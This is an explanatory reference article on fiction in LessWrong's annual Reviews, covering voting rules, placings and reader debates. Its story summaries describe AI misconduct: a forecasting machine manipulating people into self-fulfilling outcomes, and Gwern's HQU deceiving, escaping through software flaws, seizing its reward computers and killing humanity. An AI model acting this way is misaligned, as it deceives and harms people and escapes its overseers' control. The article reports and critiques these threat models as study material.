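# Fiction and parables in the LessWrong annual Reviews, 2018 to 2024

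## How the Review works and where stories placed

LessWrong is a web forum about rationality and the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Most posts are essays, research notes or book reviews, but some users write fiction: fables, short stories, arguments between characters, and accounts of the next few years of AI told as if they had already happened. Several of these have come near the top of the site's yearly vote on its best writing.

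In the LessWrong Review, users nominate, review and then vote on posts from an earlier year. Posts already have a score, called karma, from readers' ordinary up and down votes, but karma accumulates while a post is new and people are excited about it. LessWrong likens the Review to peer review, and leaves at least a year between a post and its Review vote so that hype can fade and flaws can surface. The first Review covered posts from 2018, and the seventh, on posts from 2024, finished in February 2026. Each Review is named after the year of its posts, so the 2022 Review ended in early 2024.

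The Review has no separate category for stories. Voters score them on the same ballot as technical papers on neural networks and advice about iron deficiency.

### From 5,330 posts to 168

The Review's steps have changed little over the years. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), Oliver Habryka of the site's team listed them as two weeks of nomination, four weeks of reviewing and two weeks of final voting. Ben Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) gives the counts for each step.

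Users nominate posts in a preliminary vote. Anyone whose account predates the year under review can vote on any post from that year, and a post needs at least two votes to advance. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 579 received a nomination and 363 received the two votes they needed. The team disagreed about whether negative votes should count towards the two. Habryka thought they should, because a user who bothers to vote against a post has probably noticed something worth a review. A colleague doubted that posts nobody liked were worth anyone's time.

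In the next phase, users write reviews, which are comments that assess a post with hindsight. A post needs only one review to reach the final ballot, and its author may write it. In the 2022 Review, only 168 of the 363 remaining posts had a review by the deadline. The team tries to encourage reviewing with money, and gave prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of that year's 227 reviews.

The low bar helps fiction, since a story that most users skipped can still reach the ballot if two people give it preliminary votes and one of them writes a review. The guidance to reviewers suits fiction less well. Habryka's suggested questions include whether the post makes accurate claims and whether it has a testable subclaim. The events in a fable are invented, so a reviewer has to work out the author's general point before asking whether it is true, and two reviewers may well infer different points.

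In the last two weeks of the Review, users vote on the remaining posts. Of the 168 posts on the 2022 ballot, 161 finished with a positive total. Roughly the top fifty posts of each year go into a permanent collection, the Best of LessWrong.

### What a vote costs

The final vote uses quadratic voting. Every voter has 500 points, and each extra unit of strength on a vote takes one more point than the last. In *2020 Review* (2022), Raymond Arnold, also of the site's team, gives the total for a vote of strength n as (n² + n)/2 points. A vote of 1 ("good") takes 1 point, a vote of 4 ("quite important") takes 10, and a vote of 9 ("extremely important") takes 45. Negative votes, from −1 to −9, work the same way.

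A voter who thinks one story was among the best things on the site that year might give it a 9, which uses 45 points, or 9% of the 500-point budget. Ten more votes of 9 would bring the total to 495, and the last five points would cover five votes of 1. The voter would then have given 104 units of strength to 16 posts. Someone with milder opinions could use all 500 points to give fifty posts a 4, for a total of 200 units, because stronger votes use more points per unit.

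Voters may exceed the points budget, but doing so weakens all their votes. Someone who gives twenty posts a 9 uses 900 points, which is 1.8 times the budget, so the software divides the points used by each vote by 1.8. Each 9 then uses 25 points instead of 45. Solving (n² + n)/2 = 25 gives a strength of about 6.6.

The voting criteria matter a good deal for fiction. According to Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), the team asked users in that Review to vote for posts that they thought had made a "significant intellectual contribution". The 2022 guidance was similar and described a 9 as a crucial piece of intellectual progress. A voter who followed these instructions strictly would give nothing to a moving, beautifully written story that contained no idea they could use. It is hard to say how many voters were that strict. One user, commenting on a later announcement, listed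 other things that people weigh, such as whether a post was important to them personally or whether they had often referred to it.

### Whose votes count for more

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review, and 59 of the 430 who qualified did so, as Pace reported in *2018 Review* (2020). Users with less karma could also vote in the next Review, which drew 88 voters, 61 of them from the 1,000-karma group. In *2019 Review* (2021), Arnold and Habryka published that group's ranking as the main result and said the team would give it more weight when choosing posts for a book.

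Voters as a whole and the 1,000-karma users mostly agreed. In the 2020 Review, their top tens were nearly the same, but they differed on first place. Voters as a whole put microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid, far ahead of everything else, while the 1,000-karma users preferred a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive. The team later settled on counting an established user's vote three times.

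Arnold disliked the sudden jump at 1,000 karma and removed it for posts from 2023. He explains in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) that the site now multiplies each Review vote by the user's "strong vote power", the weight of that user's strongest ordinary vote. This power rises quickly to about 6 and then slowly, because each further point takes about twice as much karma as the one before. Most long-standing users have 8 or 9 and a few have 14. But a 4 from a user with power 14 counts for 56, slightly more than the 54 for a 9 from a user with power 6. The 2024 Review kept this rule.

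None of these rankings is exact, and a gap of five places between two stories in the middle of a list means very little. Pace estimated that in 2018, when a typical post had about 17 voters, two or three people with moderately strong views could shift a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it around ten places. One voter that year spent 465 of 500 points on a single vote of −30 against "Realism about Rationality". The team had also forgotten to shuffle the ballot, and posts near the top of the page attracted 15 to 30% more voters. Pace trusted the result to within about ten places, and the very top more than that. Turnout has grown since, to 211 voters for 2020, 238 for 2021, 408 for 2023 and 363 for 2024, but the ballots have grown too.

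### The placings

Stories here include fables and parables. An invented dialogue is an argument written as a conversation between made-up characters. Transcripts of real debates don't count, such as the one between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky that came 10th in 2021. A scenario is a narrative forecast, offered as a prediction or a warning. The placings for 2021 come from Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). LessWrong numbers its lists from 0, so each place below is one higher than the number on the site.

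| Year | Post | Kind | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | Invented dialogue | 2nd of 75 |
| 2019 | "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" | Story | 3rd of 116 |
| 2021 | "What 2026 looks like" | Scenario | 9th of 149 |
| 2021 | "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Scenario | 18th of 149 |
| 2021 | "Working With Monsters" | Story | 36th of 149 |
| 2022 | "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Story | 7th of 168 |
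| 2022 | "The Redaction Machine" | Story | 32nd of 168 |
| 2022 | "Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words" | Announcement of a story | 51st of 168 |
| 2022 | "Lies Told To Children" | Story | 77th of 168 |
| 2023 | "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" | Invented dialogue | 15th of 214 |
| 2023 | "The ants and the grasshopper" | Story | 20th of 214 |
| 2023 | "A Disneyland Without Children" | Story | 30th of 214 |
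| 2023 | "The Parable of the King and the Random Process" | Story | 35th of 214 |
| 2023 | "Comp Sci in 2027" | Story | 60th of 214 |
| 2023 | "The Soul Key" | Story | 91st of 214 |
| 2023 | "The King and the Golem" | Story | 123rd of 214 |
| 2023 | "Moral Reality Check" | Story | 185th of 214 |

For 2018 and 2019, the table covers only the top fifteen posts, so it omits any story that placed lower. The 2019 placing comes from the 1,000-karma voters. The table has no placings from 2020 or 2024, though fiction did appear in the 2020 Review. *2020 Review Article* (2022), Vaniver's survey of that year's posts, describes Abram Demski's "The Bayesian Tyrant" as a "simple parable" about futarchy, a proposal to let prediction markets steer policy. The table also omits a few posts whose form is uncertain, including "Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child" (34th in 2021) and "everything is okay" (96th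 in 2022).

The two highest-placed stories are about AI. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" uses a conversation about rocket science to stand for one about AI safety research. Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a machine whose predictions may help bring about the events it predicts. Both placed so near the top that noise in the vote is unlikely to explain their rank.

A lower place on a final ballot can look worse than it is, because every post there has already passed two rounds of selection. "Lies Told To Children", at 77th, came in the upper half of the 2022 ballot and in the top 1.5% of everything users published that year. "Moral Reality Check" also passed both rounds, though at 185th of 214, most voters were clearly unenthusiastic about it.

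"Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words" announces Project Lawful, a very long piece of online fiction by Yudkowsky, but is not itself fiction. Voters could have been scoring the announcement or the story, and the total doesn't show which, so the post's 51st place is weak evidence of how LessWrong users rated the story.

Scenarios need separate treatment because events can prove them wrong, while readers can judge a fable only by whether its moral holds. The clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it in 2021, aiming for a forecast detailed enough to check. Voting closed at the start of 2023, when only the first of those five years was over, so its 9th place reflects what voters thought of the attempt, and perhaps of its predictions for 2022, but not the accuracy of the whole forecast. "Another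 (outer) alignment failure story", by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, belongs with the forecasts despite its title, because he offered it as a picture of how control over AI systems might really be lost.

### Karma and votes

After the 2019 vote, Habryka said the Review would be a lot of work for nothing if the final ranking merely repeated the karma scores. He said the team had seen little correlation between the ranking and karma in both of the first two years.

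A reader who analyzed the published spreadsheet for the 2018 Review found a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its vote total, meaning that karma was associated with about an eighth of the variation in votes. The correlation rose to 0.425 after the reader removed one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. Another commenter thought that karma and vote totals rose together only up to about 150 karma, which would be expected if popular posts attract more karma simply by being popular. Some of the correlation may also come from exposure, since people vote on what they have read and more people read posts with high karma.

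"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" shows how loosely karma and Review placing are connected. In LessWrong's list of 2019 posts by karma, it has 342 points, fewer than "How to Ignore Your Emotions" with 356 and "Being the (Pareto) Best in the World" with 413. It placed above both in the Review, where "Being the (Pareto) Best in the World" came 5th and "How to Ignore Your Emotions" missed the top fifteen. The comparison is rough, because posts keep collecting karma after the Review and a high placing brings in new readers. Still, this story did better in retrospect than its karma would suggest, though one case can't show that stories in general do.

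### The books and the web page

LessWrong published the results of its first three Reviews as printed books: *A Map that Reflects the Territory* for 2018, *The Engines of Cognition* for 2019 and *The Carving of Reality* for 2020. The team worked down the ranking until it ran out of pages, skipping posts that wouldn't make sense in print. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" appeared in the 2019 set, in the section titled "Failure". The same section included Christiano's "What failure looks like", an essay on how AI could go wrong that had won that year's vote.

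The books sold thousands of copies but lost money once the team counted its own time, which Habryka estimated at four to five staff months for each set. Whenever the margins changed, the team had to recheck about a thousand pages. In December 2023 he announced that there would be no book for 2021 or 2022, so "Working With Monsters", "The Redaction Machine" and the other stories from those years could not appear in one.

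A web page took over in February 2024. The user kave introduced it as "The LeastWrong" in *New LessWrong review winner UI* (2024). It showed the top fifty posts of every year, each with a piece of AI-generated art. Several users disliked the name. One objected that it implied a contest in accuracy, when voters also reward originality and depth and often honour ideas that would be important if true. The team changed the name to "Best of LessWrong".

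The page sorts the winners under six headings: Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. None of these is for fiction, so every winning story is filed by subject. A file in LessWrong's code, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, preserves an early sorting with broader labels. It puts "The Rocket Alignment Problem" and "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" under "ai", alongside technical papers. "Working With Monsters" and "The Redaction Machine" are under "misc", and so is the Project Lawful announcement, although it came 51st. (The file also includes the 51st post of 2021, so the cutoff seems to have been 51 rather than the advertised fifty.) Other posts in "misc" include "Elephant seal 2", an essay on nonprofit boards and an account of making a vaccine at home.

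## The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who studies the theory of rational agents, posted "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" in October 2019, and it came 3rd in that year's Review. In the story, a company called PredictCorp is building a machine to answer any question about the future, and trains it only to predict well. Demski argues that such a machine may still come to shape the events it predicts, because once people act on its forecasts, it can make a forecast come true by changing what they do.

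The story is the second of six posts in Demski's series *Partial Agency* (2019). He tells it in the second person, and "you" are a different character from part to part. The same worry spreads through the company, and each character has a new theory about what the machine will do.

### The founder's rule

An intern warns PredictCorp's founder that once everyone uses the Predict-O-Matic, stocks will rise if it predicts they will, and many people will vote based on its forecasts. These would be self-fulfilling prophecies, which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as prophecies that become more likely because someone makes them. The founder says the machine will still be an impartial observer. The intern replies that several different forecasts might each come true if announced, and since the machine has to give one of them, it is choosing a future.

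The founder suggests choosing at random. The intern thinks far too much is at stake for that and wants to teach the machine human values. The founder refuses because nobody would trust a forecaster whose makers had built in their own values. The founder instead settles on a neutral-sounding rule, under which the machine will give whichever answer has the lowest expected error.

The rule isn't neutral, as an example made up for this reference shows. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this month. If p is below one half, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.30. If p is one half or more, they panic and the chance is 0.98. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 are both accurate, because publishing either one makes it the true chance of a run.

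A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected error is 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21 for publishing 0.30, and 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.02, for publishing 0.98. Both forecasts match the probability of a run once they are published, but the second has about a tenth of the expected error because a nearly certain event leaves less room for error, so the machine publishes the second under the founder's rule.

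The intern gradually reaches a similar conclusion. At first the intern thinks the rule will probably favour stable stock prices and moderate politicians, but then considers that extreme politics might be easier to predict. The intern keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

### What training rewards

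The intern takes the problem to an engineer, who objects to the intern's use of the word "optimize". After each error, the training algorithm adjusts the machine so that it would have made a smaller one. That is different from a person trying to reduce errors by any available means. The intern accepts this but points out that training produces a strategy for answering questions, which might involve manipulating people if that made the answers more accurate. For example, someone who asks which groceries they will use next week may well buy whatever the machine lists.

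The engineer's spouse, an economist, compares the machine to a politician. A politician who makes sacrifices for the distant future will look worse at the next election than a rival who makes none. Likewise, a strategy that gives a worse forecast today to make tomorrow's questions easier will lose to one that gives the best forecast today.

Demski had already made this argument without characters in *Partial Agency*, the essay that opens the series. Partial agency is his term for optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others. For example, when a belief doesn't match the world, people try to change the belief rather than the world. Suppose a neural network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Training on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that answered it well, which may not be the parts that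 made it easy. Training therefore penalizes the manipulative parts for the worse answer but spreads the later gain across other parts too. Parts that answer each question as well as possible will tend to replace them. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it trains a system by giving its earlier actions credit for later rewards.

The argument doesn't cover self-fulfilling forecasts. It addresses manipulation that lowers accuracy now to raise it later, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast raises accuracy on the current question. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, raised the related problem that a capable enough model might overwrite the stored answer used to score its output. Demski agreed that a short-sighted system might still manipulate the result of the current question.

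In the story, a mathematician doubts that the machine would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. Training moves its answers towards what happened, whereas reinforcement learning would move them towards whatever scores best. If people react to each forecast by doing something else, the corrections could cycle forever.

The bank run shows how much this distinction matters. If the machine publishes 0.30, runs happen in 30% of cases, so its corrections cancel out on average and don't move it towards 0.98. If it starts at 0.60, runs happen in 98% of cases and its forecast climbs to 0.98. With this kind of training, the result depends mostly on the starting point. The lower error at 0.98 matters only if training compares whole forecasting methods by their resulting errors. For example, developers might release many versions of the machine to separate groups of customers and keep those with the lowest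 error, which would be the ones that announce bank runs.

The pressure also depends on people seeing the forecast before the outcome occurs. If developers train the machine on old records, its forecasts can't change whether a bank run took place. Nor can they affect the outcome if only an automated scorer sees them during training. Such a machine could still set off a bank run once people started using it, but training wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

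### Jelly beans and the ending

The economist later decides that the machine is better compared to a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Traders in a good market profit by knowing something that others don't, and one way to know what will happen is to cause it. A trader could bet on an assassination and carry it out, or bet that jelly beans will flood the streets and put them there. A company's boss could bet against the company and then ruin it. On this view, the machine has an incentive to make the world more surprising, the opposite of what the intern feared.

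The engineer brings the founder an even stranger version, in which the machine might maximize prediction error because minimizing in one direction means maximizing in the other. The founder can't make sense of this. Demski later called the idea a conjecture that occurred to him while writing, and joked that the engineer was trying to impress the boss.

In part 9, the final part, "you" are a large cluster of connections inside the Predict-O-Matic that has learned to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because it produces useful information. The cluster also distorts some answers for its own purposes, but it adds more accuracy elsewhere than it loses this way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this mesa-optimization, meaning that a trained model is itself an optimizer. The introduction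 to that work ranked one place above the story in the *2019 Review*. The economist's argument about rivals may not apply here. *Partial Agency* explains that other parts of a network may lack the information to take advantage of an intelligent optimizer's plans, so training keeps strengthening the optimizer. None of the characters foresees this, and Demski said he meant the ending partly to show that everyone had been wrong.

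### Does the machine need to recognize itself?

Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that self-fulfilling forecasts wouldn't arise by default. He called current learning algorithms "dualists" because they treat data about themselves like any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's model of the world might include a device that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would identify that device as the Predict-O-Matic itself.

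Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and will stay that way for a month. The analyst realizes that publishing this opinion would make investors sell, which would make it false, and so looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include. A system can't use its own forecast as an input while it is still working the forecast out. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly how a dualist machine might go wrong.

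Evan Hubinger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought training would produce self-recognition anyway, because it tends to favour simple models. A predictor that had to model itself would otherwise store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world. Using the same machinery for both is simpler. Maxwell replied that systems don't automatically have knowledge of their own workings, just as having a brain doesn't make anyone a neuroscientist. Hubinger answered that the predictor needs to model only its own way of predicting, not its weights, but neither persuaded the other.

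Demski's reply makes this disagreement less important. He describes a person who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do, and usually does what it predicts. The forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behaviour more regular still. The forecasts become self-fulfilling, although the machine isn't designed to make them so and the person isn't trying to.

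In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives a mathematical model of this kind of drift. On each round a machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats each outcome as having a fixed probability that its predictions don't affect. It estimates that probability from past rounds and predicts A or B at random in the estimated proportions. Suppose it predicts B in a fraction f of rounds. B then happens in a fraction f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly more than f, so the machine raises its estimate and predicts B more often. If f is 0.50, for instance, B happens 50.5% of the time. The process stops only when the machine always predicts B.

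This is strong evidence against the idea that a predictor needs to recognize itself, since Kosoy's machine has no concept of itself. But it doesn't show that every predictor will drift, because the small bias towards B comes from the numbers she chose, and a learner in the bank-run example could stay at 0.30 indefinitely.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found the source of much of the disagreement. Maxwell had in mind a machine that learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that such a machine would probably stay dualist. Finnveden had in mind one that makes forecasts in the real world and learns from what happens next, a form of training that would favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and wasn't the design he meant. Finnveden worried that developers might build the second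 kind of machine while thinking they were building the first.

The prize went to a user named Bunthut, plus $10 of interest because Maxwell awarded it late. In Bunthut's example, the Predict-O-Matic has somehow come to believe that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips, but it doesn't know that it is the box. When the owner asks whether some digital records will survive for a century, the machine works out that the box would give a very low probability, because the owner would then neglect the records and switch to paper. That makes a low probability the correct answer, so the machine gives it. Maxwell accepted in a follow-up that self-awareness wasn't the main problem. Among other remedies, he suggested asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast.

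Later writers have continued to disagree about incentives. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), whose author credits long discussions with Demski, counts a behaviour as incentivized if doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. The post argues that training on prediction doesn't incentivize "4th-wall-breaking", which roughly means reasoning about the system's own effects on the world outside its task. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) argues that judging a question-answering AI by its accuracy gives it a reason to make the world more predictable, and uses a highly trusted stock-market forecaster as an example. Whether a system has such an incentive depends largely on whether training scores its forecasts against events that those forecasts could have changed.

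### Reviews and real cases

The story has only two reviews on LessWrong. The reviewer fiddler found it incredibly useful as a concrete example of how a powerful AI that seems harmless could cause trouble, and liked its detailed treatment of optimization. But fiddler strongly disliked part 9, where the Predict-O-Matic deliberately influences people's personalities even though this makes its short-term predictions less accurate. That seemed to fiddler to contradict the rest of the story, and fiddler would have minded it less if the Predict-O-Matic had done it to predict more accurately.

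fiddler is right that the ending changes the argument. Most of the story is about how the pursuit of accuracy alone could lead to manipulation, while the cluster in part 9 gives up some accuracy for other goals. It is possible for training to produce such a cluster, but the story gives little reason to think it likely, and the main point stands without it.

Demski wrote a few days later that he was very uncertain about the ideas in the story, and that a story had been easier to write because its characters could state their views confidently, without caveats. He was more interested in understanding how such systems behave than in whether things would turn out well. He also accepted Hubinger's criticism that the characters discuss only where training leads in the long run and ignore inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others, which could by itself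 produce an inner optimizer.

A year later, Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) collected cases that resemble the story. In 2017 a mysterious pollster called Delphi Analytica reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26% in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. One researcher suspected that the people behind the poll wanted both to move the market and to fool journalists. Sempere also quotes an older paper on election polling, which proves that a pollster can always find at least one forecast that comes true without changing the winner. As in the bank-run problem, another forecast may also come true but elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

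The cases are better evidence that forecasts affect events than that trained systems learn to exploit the effect. Most involve people with ordinary motives, and one commenter objected that real-world goals usually distort predictions, rather than the reverse. Another commenter gave an example closer to the story, in which a shop orders stock according to its sales forecast and can't sell more than it ordered. If demand is twice the forecast, the shop sells out and the forecast looks perfect.

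Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Sempere's example is a 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases, which proved far too high but helped to prompt the international response that contained the disease. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) considers when forecasts by a market oracle, a recognized forecaster with significant influence over investors, would defeat themselves. He finds that it is often hard to know whether a forecast is more likely to defeat or fulfil itself. It is also hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and the public may stop listening to a forecaster after too many false alarms. A teacher who keeps warning students that they will fail, for instance, may stop being believed, and might get them to study more by giving no warning. Levmore writes about how people respond to forecasts, not how to train a predictor,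 but the bank-run example depends on that response. If a published 0.98 led regulators to rescue the bank, the forecast would be badly wrong, and training would no longer favour it.

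## Other stories and dialogues about AI

Readers of "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" argued mostly about whether a real machine would behave like the one in the story. Other AI fiction raised the same doubt among readers, and in several cases commenters tested the author's idea more rigorously than the story did.

### The Rocket Alignment Problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "The Rocket Alignment Problem" in 2018 to explain the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. MIRI's researchers were doing abstract mathematics that they hoped would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many critics couldn't see what the mathematics had to do with AI.

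The dialogue takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Alfonso, who believes the Sun circles the Earth, has heard that her institute worries about evil spirits taking over "spaceplanes". Beth is actually worried that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Pointing the nose at the Moon won't work, and neither will pointing it at where the Moon will be on arrival. Alfonso says the pilot can steer along the way, but Beth suspects that steering fins stop working high up.

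Beth's colleagues are studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no air. Alfonso points out that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannon problem easy, so it is alarming that her institute can't solve it.

With Newton's physics, the answer takes a few lines. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres, so a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second never gets closer to the ground. The same laws govern a flight to the Moon.

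Beth calls this the "tiling positions" problem, a pun on "tiling agents", MIRI's research into how an AI could be sure that the AIs it builds will behave as it does. She also works on "logical undiscreteness", which is calculus under another name. It represents logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. She replies that current methods have roughly no chance of reaching the Moon, and she is trying to raise that chance above zero. She argues that a plan that clearly works in a simplified world might work in the real one, but a vague plan almost certainly won't, because whenever a critic describes a way it could fail, its author can say that the rocket won't do that.

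Users who nominated the dialogue for the 2018 Review said it had helped them understand why MIRI's research might matter. The most detailed review came from someone who already took AI risk seriously but doubted MIRI's approach. This reviewer liked the analogy but found two gaps in it. Alfonso's engineers could simply launch rockets and learn from the misses, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that the first serious failure with a very capable AI could kill everyone. The dialogue never mentions this. (Another reader wrote extra lines for Beth, in which the first rocket to miss the Moon destroys the Earth and the Sun as well.)

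The reviewer's other point, which is harder to answer, is that a theory of how ideal agents reason might not give researchers any way to control one. Engineers can control a rocket's thrust and direction, so once they understand orbits, they know how to steer it to the Moon. But researchers could understand perfectly how an AI would pursue its goals and still have no way to give it the right ones.

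An engineer in the comments took Alfonso's side, arguing that a curve fitted to data from early launches would be accurate enough without a full theory of gravity. A defender doubted that basic research could be hurried like that, and said that in the dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky was only describing how little he thinks people understand about alignment, not arguing that he is right. That seems the fairest reading, though it means a sceptic has to look elsewhere for evidence. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, since many of the remaining problems were at least as difficult.

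### It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" in 2022. The story describes a rapid AI takeover using only kinds of neural network that existed at the time, and links to research papers throughout. The title recalls Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Word, whose name AI safety writers borrowed for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

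A researcher at a company called MoogleBook needs error bars to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts another run of HQU, an experimental system that searches for better ways to train neural networks. The run is too small to require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. HQU has learned from a huge amount of internet text, including an old dialogue about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people.

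HQU is good at role-play, and Clippy's circumstances match its own, so it begins to consider that it might be Clippy. It estimates that acting like Clippy would bring an astronomical reward, which makes even a small chance worth acting on. It plans to seize the computers that set its reward and make sure nobody can ever interrupt them. *Clippy²*, a summary on the forum Scanalyst, places all of this on the first day.

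HQU then escapes through software flaws, spreads across the internet and uses social media to keep people distracted. It sets off a nuclear war and releases artificial plagues. Finally, nanomachines kill everyone, and HQU starts covering the world with computers.

The research behind the story is mostly about training. For example, Gwern compares HQU's ability to predict rewards to that of MuZero, a real game-playing program that learns a model of its game. He also cites MuZero for the idea that a network can learn to search through possible moves internally. The commenter LGS objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that MuZero's network trains by predicting the results of that search, so it may have learned to do some searching itself. The citation therefore shows that a network could learn to search internally, but not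 that one has.

Gwern invented the way these parts fit together, and one reader who knew most of the papers couldn't make sense of it. HQU seems to be an outer search that tries a huge number of candidate programs, each of which learns about the world during its own run. If the dangerous AI is one of these candidates, it has to build its understanding of the world from nothing and loses it when the run ends. And if MoogleBook has enough computing power to run something that capable so many times, slightly simpler systems should have taken over the world already. This is the most damaging objection to the story, because the story's main appeal is that every step is technically realistic.

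Readers also questioned HQU's decision to model itself on Clippy. One asked why it didn't follow stories about friendly AIs instead, since it could behave well at first and still take over later if it turned out to be Clippy. Others answered that the friendly stories don't promise more reward, and that waiting might let a rival take over first. Another reader doubted that HQU would want reward at all, because training reinforces whatever a system did before it received a reward, which needn't produce a system that plans to maximize reward. Demski's engineer makes a similar complaint about the word "optimize".

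The later steps have less support. HQU exploits a mistake with decimal numbers in a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A cryptographer said nobody builds such proofs that way because they would be hopelessly slow. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers make terrible design decisions all the time. The cryptographer also thought HQU would run at less than a hundred-thousandth of its original speed once spread across rented computers.

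Several readers thought that taking over the physical world would be much slower than Gwern suggests. He pointed to the war and the plagues, which need no new factories because companies already make DNA to order. One commenter accepted that HQU could kill everyone this way but said its main difficulty would come afterwards, in keeping mines, power stations and data centres running with whatever robots people had left behind. In a short review, one reader acknowledged clear criticisms of the story but called it one of the best posts of its era.

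### A Disneyland Without Children

L Rudolf L's "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023) describes a slower disaster, in which no single AI takes over. Two travellers, Alice and Charlie, reach a planet that has never answered their radio signals. They are looking for help against the Blight, a region of dimming stars spreading towards their home at a third of the speed of light.

A grey grid of factories covers nearly all the land. In one of them, robot arms sew black eyes onto purple plush toys, which driverless trucks carry away. Other factories build electric cars that nobody drives, and machines later recycle them. The planet's computers still send each other emails in ordinary language.

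In a cave, the travellers find a skeleton beside a cabinet of discs. The discs contain a short history of the planet, which is recognizably Earth, so Alice and Charlie are the aliens. The recent history is mostly headlines. AI takes over office work and then whole companies. Automated firms earn 2.5 times the returns of others, and boards replace their managers to keep up. Officials order a raid on an organization that may be breaking the AI rules, but the police force is largely automated too, and the raid never happens. Farming companies switch to industries that make better use of land, and people starve. In the final video, a dying man says he is enormously rich on paper but can't find food.

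The economy in the story stops serving people because it stops needing them as workers, managers or customers. No company can risk ending its automation while its competitors continue, and the AIs keep raising profits long after those profits have stopped benefiting anyone. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once people aim for it. The title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the plot draws on Christiano's "What failure looks like".

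One reader asked who was buying all these products. Part of the answer is that companies can sell to each other. For example, a mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine. Both can report rising sales until the ore runs out, although no person buys anything. This could explain the trucks and solar panels. The plush toys are harder to explain because no company needs them to make anything else, so some AI would have to be buying or producing them just to meet a target.

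The same reader asked why shareholders didn't sell when they saw where things were heading. Selling wouldn't have stopped anything, since someone else would have bought the shares and collected the profits. The reader also argued that language models already understand what people mean by maximizing shareholder value, so they wouldn't pursue it to absurd lengths. L Rudolf L accepted that these exact events were unlikely, because they require AIs capable enough to run an economy but not so powerful that one takes over or spreads into space. But L Rudolf L didn't think sensible language was good evidence of sensible behaviour, since an AI could write the right things about social responsibility and still do terrible damage.

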